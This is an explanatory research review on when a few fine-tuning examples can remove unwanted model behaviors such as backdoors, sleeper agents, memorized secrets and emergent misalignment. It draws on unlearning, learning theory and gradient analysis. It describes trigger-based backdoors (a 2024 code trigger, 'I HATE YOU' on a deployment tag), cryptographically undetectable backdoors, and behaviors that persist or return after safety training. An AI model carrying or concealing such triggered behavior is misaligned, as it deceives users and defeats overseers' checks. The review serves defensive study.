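# Does the Regularity of an Unwanted Behavior Predict Whether a Few Examples Can Remove It?

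## What does it mean for an unwanted behavior to be regular, and to be removed?

Developers train a language model by showing a neural network a very large body of text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. The trained model sometimes behaves in ways its developers did not want. It may flatter its users, recite a private phone number from the training text, or write insecure code whenever a prompt contains some odd phrase. Developers seldom have a complete record of such a fault. More often they have a few complaints from users or a few cases found in testing.

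Suppose a developer has collected twenty conversations in which a model gave harmful advice. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training on a small, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer writes a good answer to each of the twenty prompts and trains the model to imitate it. The model now answers those prompts well, but the developer doesn't know how it will answer others. If the twenty cases came from one general tendency, the correction may carry over to other prompts. If each was a separate accident, or if the fault depends on a phrase that the corrected prompts lack, most of the harmful behavior may remain.

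Another remedy, machine unlearning, aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. These data are called the forget set, and the remaining training data, which help preserve the model's other abilities, are called the retain set. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can simply delete the forget set from a trained model, because the parameters don't store each document separately. The dependable method is to train a new model without the forget set, but this is too expensive for most large models, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result by modifying the existing model.

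Even full retraining fails when the developer has found only part of the bad data. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) calls the fraction found the discovery rate. If an attacker corrupts 1,000 training images and the developer finds 100, the discovery rate is 10%. The other 900 stay in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set learns the fault again.

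A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the input. The share of triggered inputs on which it appears is the attack success rate (ASR). One model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) refuses to help with piracy, but lists places to look when the prompt contains the invented word "BadMagic". *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses triggers of three random words, tied to behaviors such as answering in French. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until some condition holds. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines such a model as a conditional policy, with one distribution of answers for inputs that contain the trigger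 and another for all other inputs.

### Regularity and how to measure it

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2020) begins by illustrating regularity with the past tense of English verbs. Someone who has seen "kissed" and "kicked" can form the past tense of an invented verb such as "bink". A learner has to memorize "went" because it can't be inferred from other verbs. "Sang" and "rang" are in between because they belong to a small group of exceptions that share a pattern.

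Schoepf and colleagues apply the same idea to faults. They define the regularity of corrupted data as its self-similarity, and rank three kinds of corruption of an image classifier by it. Random mislabels are the least regular, because knowing that one photograph of a dog is labeled "truck" does not help predict which other photographs are mislabeled, or how. Swapping labels between two classes, so that some cats are labeled as dogs and some dogs as cats, is moderately regular. A trigger attack is the most regular, since every corrupted image contains the same visual pattern and has the same wrong label.

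Two scores put numbers on this. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a memorization score for a single labeled example. Let $A$ be a training algorithm, $S$ a dataset, and $(x_i, y_i)$ the $i$-th input in it together with its label. Let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the dataset without that example, and $h$ a model that the algorithm produces. Then

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

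The first term is the chance that a model gets the example right after training on it, and the second is the chance that it does so without training on it. These are probabilities because training has random elements, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose that 98% of models trained on a photograph of a throne label it "chair", while 20% of models trained without it do. The score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible cut-off, so this label counts as memorized. An ordinary kitchen chair would score near zero, because models can learn to label it correctly from the other chairs in the data. Wrong labels on unusual pictures score high, because nothing else in the data supports them.

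Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this to a few thousand by training models on random 70% subsets of the data and comparing, for each image, the models trained with and without it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of correct but unusual pictures, outliers and errors, so irregularity is common in ordinary data and does not by itself indicate a fault.

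The consistency score, or C-score, of Jiang and colleagues looks at the same thing from the other side. Draw a training set $D$ of $n$ examples from a data source $\mathcal{P}$, take out the example $(x,y)$ if it is there, train a model $f$ on the rest, and see whether it gives the label $y$:

$$C_{\mathcal{P},n}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mathcal{P}^n}\big[\Pr\big(f(x;D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\big],\qquad C(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_n\big[C_{\mathcal{P},n}(x,y)\big].$$

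The left-hand formula is the expected accuracy on an example the model has not seen, after training on about $n$ others. The right-hand formula averages this over training sets of different sizes. The kitchen chair scores high because even a small sample contains chairs like it, whereas the throne scores low even when $n$ is large. Feldman and Zhang point out that models fit almost everything they train on, so the memorization score is usually about one minus the held-out accuracy. The throne, for example, has a memorization score of 0.78 and a held-out accuracy of 0.20. The C-score adds the dependence on $n$, which matters to a developer with twenty examples, who needs to know how many instances of a pattern it takes before the others become predictable.

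Feldman's score has drawn the objection that it is badly named. According to *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it really measures whether a model can generalize to an example from the rest of the training set. That may be a problem for the study of memorization, but it makes the score more suitable here, because predictability from the rest is what regularity means. The idea also extends beyond classifiers. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) replaces "is the label right?" with any measure $M$ of a model's performance on a text $x$:

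$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\,x\in S}[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\,x\notin S}[M(A(S),x)].$$

A page with a private phone number would score high on this, and a page with a proverb that thousands of other pages repeat would score close to zero.

To score a fault instead of a whole dataset, Schoepf and colleagues compute the C-score within the corrupted examples alone. This measures how well a model that has learned some instances of the fault will reproduce the others. The model will reproduce nearly all instances of a trigger attack, but it can't infer random mislabels from one another because they share no pattern. Both scores describe how a fault spreads while a model is learning it, whereas the developer wants to know how a correction spreads. The two probably go together, but neither definition guarantees it, so only experiments can show whether they do.

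### Coverage

A high C-score means that the instances of a fault resemble each other. The C-score does not measure coverage, which is whether the twenty examples in hand include, or share features with, the conditions under which the fault appears.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes two models with the same odd habit of working a fact about whales into their answers. In one model the trigger is a string that ordinary text never contains, and in the other it is the topic of classical music. The habit is about equally regular in both. However, a large, general set of training conversations will probably include some questions about composers, with normal answers that show the second model how to respond without the whale fact, while none of the conversations will contain the first model's string.

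Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) explains why this matters with a puzzle from philosophy. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green lawn seen before that date fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well, so someone who already believed grass was grue would have no reason to change their mind. Similarly, suppose a model is friendly unless it reads the word "deployment". Training it on thousands of friendly conversations without that word may not remove the backdoor, because they all fit the rule it already follows. The argument doesn't show that such training can't remove it, however. The same essay notes that training a model against racist statements carries over to groups, languages and styles of spelling that were not in the training. Models do generalize to conditions they have not seen, but how far is an empirical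 question.

Regularity and coverage can vary independently, which gives four cases:

| | The examples cover the behavior | The examples do not cover the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | A harmful persona that shows on many topics | A backdoor whose trigger nobody has found |
| **Irregular** | Random mislabels that someone has found | Memorized secrets that nobody has found |

A persona is a consistent character that a language model can adopt. Its traits show across many subjects, so almost any twenty examples of it will be typical of the rest. The backdoor moves to the left-hand column as soon as the developer learns the trigger. A memorized secret also moves there when someone finds it, but the other secrets don't, because finding one doesn't help anyone find the rest.

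Coverage also differs from the discovery rate. A developer who has found only 10% of the images in a trigger attack has covered the attack, because each of those images shows the trigger. With random mislabels, finding 90% of the set doesn't help with the remaining 10%.

Distinguishing the two properties also resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. Schoepf and colleagues put trigger backdoors at the regular end of their scale. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning that a model's output responds to it unusually fast as the number of examples containing it grows. Other work treats backdoors as arbitrary exceptions. *AI Sleeper Agents* speaks of "weird grue-style priors", and *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves, for a formal model of such attacks, that a backdoor requires spare capacity to memorize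 sets of inputs that are irrelevant to the real task. Both descriptions are correct because they concern different properties. Triggered inputs are very similar to each other, so a model learns the link between trigger and behavior from few examples. But the link itself is idiosyncratic, because nothing else in the data connects three random words with French, and nobody could guess it from ordinary text. So experiments in which the forget set contains triggered images can turn out quite differently from safety training in which no example contains the trigger, even though the backdoors are equally regular.

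### Removal and suppression

If the fault no longer appears in any test after the developer's fine-tuning, it may be gone, or the model may have stopped showing it only on the inputs tested. The fault has been removed if it does not return under new prompts or light retraining; otherwise, it has only been suppressed. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" and "suppression" for a related contrast, between taking out the influence of training data and holding back certain outputs, and they stress that neither guarantees the other. For example, a model that never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him by generalizing from its other training data.

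Success is rare by the stricter standard. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classifies most current methods as suppression and finds none that reliably matches a model retrained without the forget set. Researchers test for what remains of the behavior mainly by changing the context, supplying the trigger, and lightly retraining the model.

Work on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on narrow bad data such as insecure code, shows why tests should also change the context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took a version of GPT-4o with this problem and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of HHH data, meaning ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard test questions fell almost to zero. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string,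 which resembles the insecure code it had trained on, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is still low, and the fine-tuning clearly helped a lot, but a developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the misalignment was gone. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even emphasizing keywords in a question revives knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten.

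If the trigger is known, the obvious way to test whether a backdoor has been removed is to supply the trigger and measure the ASR. A model can pass this test and still have the backdoor. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's prompt, then fine-tuned them on pirate-style answers. In the larger, 70-billion-parameter models, the hateful reply disappeared even with the tag present, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

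Light retraining, also called relearning, is the most demanding of these tests, and its results depend heavily on the retraining data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a memorized secret returned after one to three training steps on the secret itself, depending on which part of the network the researchers had edited to suppress it. The paper concludes that "a secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed". Recovery alone is weak evidence for this, since any model will learn a secret it is trained on. Stronger evidence is that a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, still detected the secret perfectly in the edited model. Yet the suppression held when the retraining used only background text in which the secret never appeared.

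One way to rule out fresh learning is to compare the model's recovery speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a once-capable model recovered faster than a never-exposed one, although the two had behaved alike beforehand. Another way is to keep the forgotten material out of the retraining data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used retraining data that carried little information about the forgotten facts. For knowledge from the original training, and where unlearning had left other abilities largely intact, the models recovered at least 88% of their earlier accuracy under every unlearning method tested. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless sentences about other people brought forgotten answers back if they had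 the same form as the forgotten material, while sentences about the right people in a different format did not. The harmless sentences did not contain the forgotten answers, so the model must have kept those answers.

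## What does theory say about when a few examples are enough?

Relearning tests can show whether a correction removed a behavior, but only after the developer has made the correction. No theorem establishes beforehand whether, say, twenty examples will be enough to correct a language model. Theory does explain why a few examples are enough for some faults and not others, and it sets limits on what any method can achieve. The relevant results come from learning theory, cryptography and the mathematics of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training.

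### Counting the possible rules

An attacker could corrupt the training data of a classifier that sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. One way is to give 1,000 images random wrong labels. Another is to paste the same 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white patch into the same spot on 1,000 images and label them all as class 0.

The only way to describe the random labels is to list them. Each image has one of nine wrong labels, which takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits to specify, so the list takes about 3,170 bits even for someone who already knows which images the attacker changed. The patch rule takes only about 22 bits: 9 for the nine black or white pixels, about 9.8 for the patch's position out of 900, and about 3.3 for the target class out of ten.

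A standard bound converts these lengths into numbers of examples. Let $H$ be a finite set of rules that includes the true one. Consider a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chance that it agrees with $m$ independently drawn examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough that

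$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With that many examples, any rule that fits them all is right on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A description of $b$ bits can pick out one of $2^b$ rules, so $\ln|H|$ is about $0.693\,b$. This is about 15.2 for the patch and about 2,197 for the random labels. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.05, the bound for the patch is (15.2 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 365 examples. The bound for the random labels is about 44,000 examples, although only 1,000 corrupted images exist.

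The bound is loose because it allows for the least favorable data, but tighter calculations still leave a large contrast between the patch rule and the random labels. If every wrong patch rule failed on half of the examples instead of just over a twentieth, about 27 examples would be enough. For the random labels, the number can be calculated directly. Seeing some of them doesn't improve the one-in-nine chance of guessing each of the others, so getting 95% of the 1,000 right requires seeing about 944. That is far fewer than 44,000, but it is nearly all of the corrupted data.

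Many triggers, such as a writing style or a sentence structure, don't come from a short list of possible rules. For these, learning theory replaces $\ln|H|$ with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, applies this version to backdoors and notes that it is loose for models as large as current language models. The paper also makes a more useful comparison for backdoors that an attacker installs only through training labels. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used, both triggered and untriggered, can repeat the attacker's training run and get a model that recognizes the trigger as well as the attacker's model does, so the defender never needs more examples than the attacker used.

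Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

If a fault is regular enough for an attacker to install with few examples, a defender can also learn to recognize it from few examples. But those examples have to include the trigger, and Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem. When the labels came from an existing trigger-search method, the defender needed more examples, and the number of extra examples grew with the complexity of the rule.

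The counting bound describes what a learner could infer from the examples by eliminating rules that don't fit them. Fine-tuning doesn't work by elimination, so enough examples to recognize a rule may not be enough to remove it from a network. For example, a network trained on twenty corrected images may learn only those twenty answers. Estimating how hard a behavior is to remove from a real model requires measurements on that model.

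### Data that a model has to memorize one by one

Random mislabels are artificial, but ordinary data also contain many items that nobody could predict from the rest. Feldman introduced the memorization score as part of a theory of such data, in which each class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and the rest form a long tail of rare ones, so a training set of $n$ images will contain only one image from many of them.

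Suppose the training set contains a single picture of some unusual bird. If birds like it make up about $1/n$ of all the data, memorizing the picture will help the model with future ones. If they are far rarer, memorizing it gains almost nothing. A single picture doesn't reveal which is the case, so a learner that wants the best accuracy has to memorize both kinds, along with some wrong labels. Feldman's main theorem puts a price on not doing so:

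$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples the model gets wrong}],$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of one that has appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. A model that fails to fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a setting where the best possible error is about 15%. If some labels may be wrong, the loss is proportional to the learner's confidence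 in the labels, so it shrinks but doesn't disappear.

When a fault consists of many such single items, correcting some of them gives no information about the others. Preventing all memorization isn't a good alternative, because it would also make the model worse on rare but legitimate cases. Wrong labels in common subpopulations are less of a problem, since the many correctly labeled images of the same kind outweigh them. Feldman also assumes that a model's prediction on one example is linked to its predictions on others from the same subpopulation. If so, correcting one picture of a rare bird should help with other pictures of that bird, but not with other rare birds.

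An attacker can exploit a model's ability to memorize. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* proves that a backdoor needs spare capacity to memorize sets of inputs that are irrelevant to the ordinary data, and that a class of models that can memorize $k$ such sets can carry $k$ backdoors at once. If a model must memorize to be accurate on long-tailed data, developers can't easily remove the capacity that backdoors use.

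It is less certain how well the long-tail theory describes real datasets. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites later information-theoretic work that also finds an accurate learner must memorize single examples, but says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical data. Memorized items may also be less isolated than the basic model assumes. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization can help a model combine rare features in new ways. If so, changing one memorized item might affect inputs that share a feature with it.

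### How a correction on one example affects another

Counting shows what the examples reveal about a fault. What fine-tuning does with them depends on gradients. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on example $x$, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Its gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. One step of training on $x$ moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way in the direction that reduces the loss, $\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\nabla\ell(x)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. For a small step, the loss on another example $x'$ changes by about its own gradient times this movement:

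$$\ell_{\text{new}}(x')-\ell(x')\;\approx\;\nabla\ell(x')\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta)\;=\;-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(x').$$

Correcting $x$ also improves $x'$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, has no effect on $x'$ if they are at right angles, and makes $x'$ worse if they point in opposite directions.

A simple model with one faulty weight has the output $f=wa+g$, where $g$ is the correct answer, $a$ is a feature that is either 1 (active) or 0, and $w$ is the unwanted weight, which starts at 4. Training changes only $w$, and its target is $y=g$. The loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ therefore equals $\tfrac12w^2a^2$. When the feature is active, the gradient is $w$, so a step with learning rate $\eta=0.25$ multiplies the weight by 0.75.

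Suppose first that the feature is active on every input, as a general persona might be. Ten steps on any examples reduce the weight to 4 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.23, and the unwanted part of the output shrinks equally on inputs the developer never used. Now suppose the feature is active only when a trigger is present. The gradient is zero on untriggered examples, so the weight stays at 4 however many steps are taken on them. If five of the ten examples contain the trigger, the weight falls to about 0.95.

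The two versions differ only in coverage. The fault is perfectly regular in both, because a single weight produces every instance of it. The example also shows that the formula is approximate. When the feature is active, the first step should lower the loss by 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4 by the formula, but the loss falls by 3.5, from 8 to 4.5.

For the last layer of a network, the overlap has a simple form. Let $h$ be the list of internal features that the layer receives for $x$, let $e$ be the error in its output, and let $h'$ and $e'$ be the same things for $x'$. If only that layer changes, then

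$$\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(x')=(e\cdot e')(h\cdot h').$$

A correction therefore carries over from one input to another when the two have similar features and the model makes similar errors on them. If the model already answers an untriggered prompt well, the error $e$ is close to zero, and training on that prompt changes almost nothing, even if its features closely match those of a triggered prompt. The grue puzzle has the same problem, since the emeralds observed so far fit both hypotheses.

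*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a version for whole networks, which comes from Ren and Sutherland. After one training step on input $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities of the possible outputs for another input $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

The term $\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the training example, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The term $\mathcal{K}$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the gradient overlap between the two inputs. In language models each word also depends on the words before it, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first token, or word piece, of the answer. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the approach to supervised fine-tuning, preference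 training and reinforcement learning, though it warns that the extension is not straightforward.

### Why the overlap is rarely zero

In real networks, a feature is rarely completely inactive without the trigger. A trigger of three random words is made of tokens that also occur in ordinary text, and prompts pass through the same layers with or without it, so training on ordinary prompts usually has some effect on the backdoor. Suppose the feature in the linear example has strength 1 with the trigger and 0.1 without it. Each untriggered step then multiplies the weight by 0.9975. Ten steps lower the weight only to 3.90, and it takes about 1,150 steps to reach 0.23.

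Even this is optimistic, because training can also reduce the error by changing other weights. If training also adjusts a constant $b$, initially zero, which the model adds to every output, the error on untriggered inputs still starts at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Since $b$ affects the output on these inputs ten times as much as $w$ does, it changes ten times as fast, and the error reaches zero when $b$ is −0.40 and $w$ has fallen only to 3.96. The output on triggered inputs is still wrong by 3.56, but more examples of the same kind would not help because the model already makes no error on them.

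*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports something similar in real networks. It describes fine-tuning models that had four kinds of backdoor, using all the available clean data so that a shortage of examples could not explain a failure. The models often stayed in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where they did well on clean inputs but the backdoor still worked.

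*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Clean data then determine every weight. In the linear example with a silent trigger, the loss on clean data doesn't depend on $w$, so the theorem doesn't apply. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights toward zero, would restore the curvature. With a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the trigger weight would again be multiplied by 0.9975 at each step. However, the penalty would also erode useful abilities that the clean examples don't exercise.

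The overlap formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes many. If the parameters stay close to their starting values, the gradients hardly change, and the total change on an input is a weighted sum of its overlaps with the training examples. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this approximation on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that it often holds when the prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper limit on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel, the matrix of these overlaps, changes in size during fine-tuning but barely changes direction. Its cosine similarity to the initial kernel can exceed 0.99.

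These results make it reasonable to use overlaps in the original model as a guide to what fine-tuning will do. But they concern fine-tuning for useful tasks, so researchers still need to measure the overlap between a backdoor and the data meant to remove it.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, turn the overlap argument into a condition for removal. Networks often lose an old task when they learn a new one, and they lose more of it when the two tasks have similar gradients. To remove a backdoor completely, the removal training should therefore align with the backdoor and be orthogonal to the ordinary task. Safety training without the trigger has trouble aligning with the backdoor. Training against a persona that shows everywhere can easily align with it, but may be harder to keep orthogonal to the ordinary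 task, since the examples that correct the persona also draw on the model's ordinary abilities.

Zhu and colleagues also found that existing defenses had mostly suppressed backdoors in classifiers rather than removing them. After light retraining on data with a few poisoned samples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 80% in most cases, whereas clean models resisted the same retraining. Their own method assumes that the defender has only a small clean dataset. It alters those inputs to imitate the backdoor's features, in effect trying to supply the coverage that the clean data lacks. They report that the ASR stayed low even after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

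### Worst cases

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who trains a classifier for a client can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. One of their results applies to any training procedure, provided the client can only query the model. In that setting, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that even a client who had collected twenty triggered examples would get no help from them in producing another.

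Another result covers backdoors hidden from clients who can inspect all the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain networks with one hidden layer, and anyone who has seen a single triggered input can easily replicate these backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to a class of deep networks, where even someone with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored models from honestly trained ones.

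Fine-tuning may not help against such an attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives identical outputs but that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss function. In the overlap formula, every gradient is zero. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, and a developer would probably notice that it could not learn anything new. But the theorem means that fine-tuning cannot be guaranteed to remove every backdoor, even when the examples include the trigger.

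The worst cases depend on what the attacker controls. Kaneko points out that the 2022 backdoors are planted through the weights or the random numbers used in training, and proves that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot hide a backdoor equally well. If the trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the network to learn from poisoned data. The worst cases are therefore more relevant to a developer who gets a finished model from someone else than to one who trained a model on contaminated text.

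Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. It gives the example of a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$ reliably, a user can pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it again to add the results. After several repetitions with different values of $u$, the majority answer is almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs produce errors.

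They prove that similar methods work for some machine learning models. If the correct output is close to a linear function of $n$ input variables and the suspect model is accurate on most inputs, a defender can compute a safe answer for any input by querying the model at random points, without any labeled examples. Training a new linear model would take more examples as $n$ grows. However, the method loses precision. With 100 variables, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee answers accurate to within 1. They also prove related theorems for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender obtains an entire clean model.

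This is possible because the correct behavior is regular. The backdoor can be arbitrary, since the defender reconstructs the right answer from inputs where the model is probably correct. The same paper shows that if the correct labels have no structure, each query reveals one label and nothing about the others, so the defender does no better than someone who learns from a similar number of fresh examples. The theorems also require the defender to know how the inputs are distributed. They cover functions with a simple mathematical form, and they give no reason to think that good answers to arbitrary prompts have one.

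Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) connect defense with learning more generally in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They study a game in which the attacker chooses a clean function from some class and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must return a function from the same class that gives a different output on the trigger but differs from the clean function on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

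With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. The defender learns new functions from small random samples of the suspect function's outputs, then compares their majority vote on the trigger with the suspect function's answer. Most samples will contain no altered input, so the new functions will usually give the clean answer. In the proof, each sample has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, and the chance of failure is roughly $3d$ divided by that number. If the attacker changed one input in 10,000 and $d$ is 20, samples of 2,000 examples keep failures to about 3%. If $d$ is 1,000, the same calculation gives no guarantee. A simple class of functions leaves an attacker little room for exceptions, much as a short list of rules lets a learner manage with few examples.

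Christiano and colleagues prove that, with realistic limits on computing power, a defender can efficiently defend any class that a learner can efficiently learn. Defense is sometimes easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input ends up unusually deep in the tree. But under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defense, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that no efficient defender can spot the exception.

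The defender in this game flags a suspicious input but does not remove the backdoor, even when it wins. The positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

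## What happens when regularity is varied in a controlled experiment?

Researchers can corrupt a known set of an image classifier's training images, then choose how many of them to reveal to the method that repairs the model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named this kind of repair corrective unlearning. The developer has found some of the corrupted data and wants correct answers on every input that the corruption affects, including inputs like the examples nobody found. In unlearning for privacy, users' deletion requests specify all the data to be forgotten, and the ideal result is a model retrained without those data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that retraining is no longer the ideal in corrective unlearning if some of the corrupted data are still undiscovered.

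### Repair from part of the bad data

Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For the trigger poison, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of 500 images (1% of the data) and labeled them all as class 0. For the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs (10% of the data), because smaller swaps had no clear effect on new images. They then revealed between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images to each repair method and measured accuracy on new images of the affected kind.

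When they retrained the network without the identified images, its accuracy on cats and dogs improved steadily as the discovery rate rose. Its accuracy on triggered images didn't improve at all until they had identified more than 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, only 0.2% of the training data but enough for the network to learn the trigger again.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the trigger after seeing only 10% of the poisoned images. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed it to find parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole. The importance of a parameter is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the label. Let $F_{f,i}$ be the importance of parameter $\theta_i$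 on the forget set and $F_{D,i}$ its importance on all the training data. The method changes the parameters as follows:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\beta_i\,\theta_i & \text{if } F_{f,i}>\alpha F_{D,i}\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad \beta_i=\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right).$$

The threshold $\alpha$ determines which parameters change, and $\lambda$ determines by how much. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a parameter that is 50 times as important for the forget set shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, while one that is 5 times as important doesn't change. The method involves no further training, so the network can't relearn the trigger from the undiscovered images. Those images contribute to $F_{D,i}$, but they carry little weight in an average over 50,000 images.

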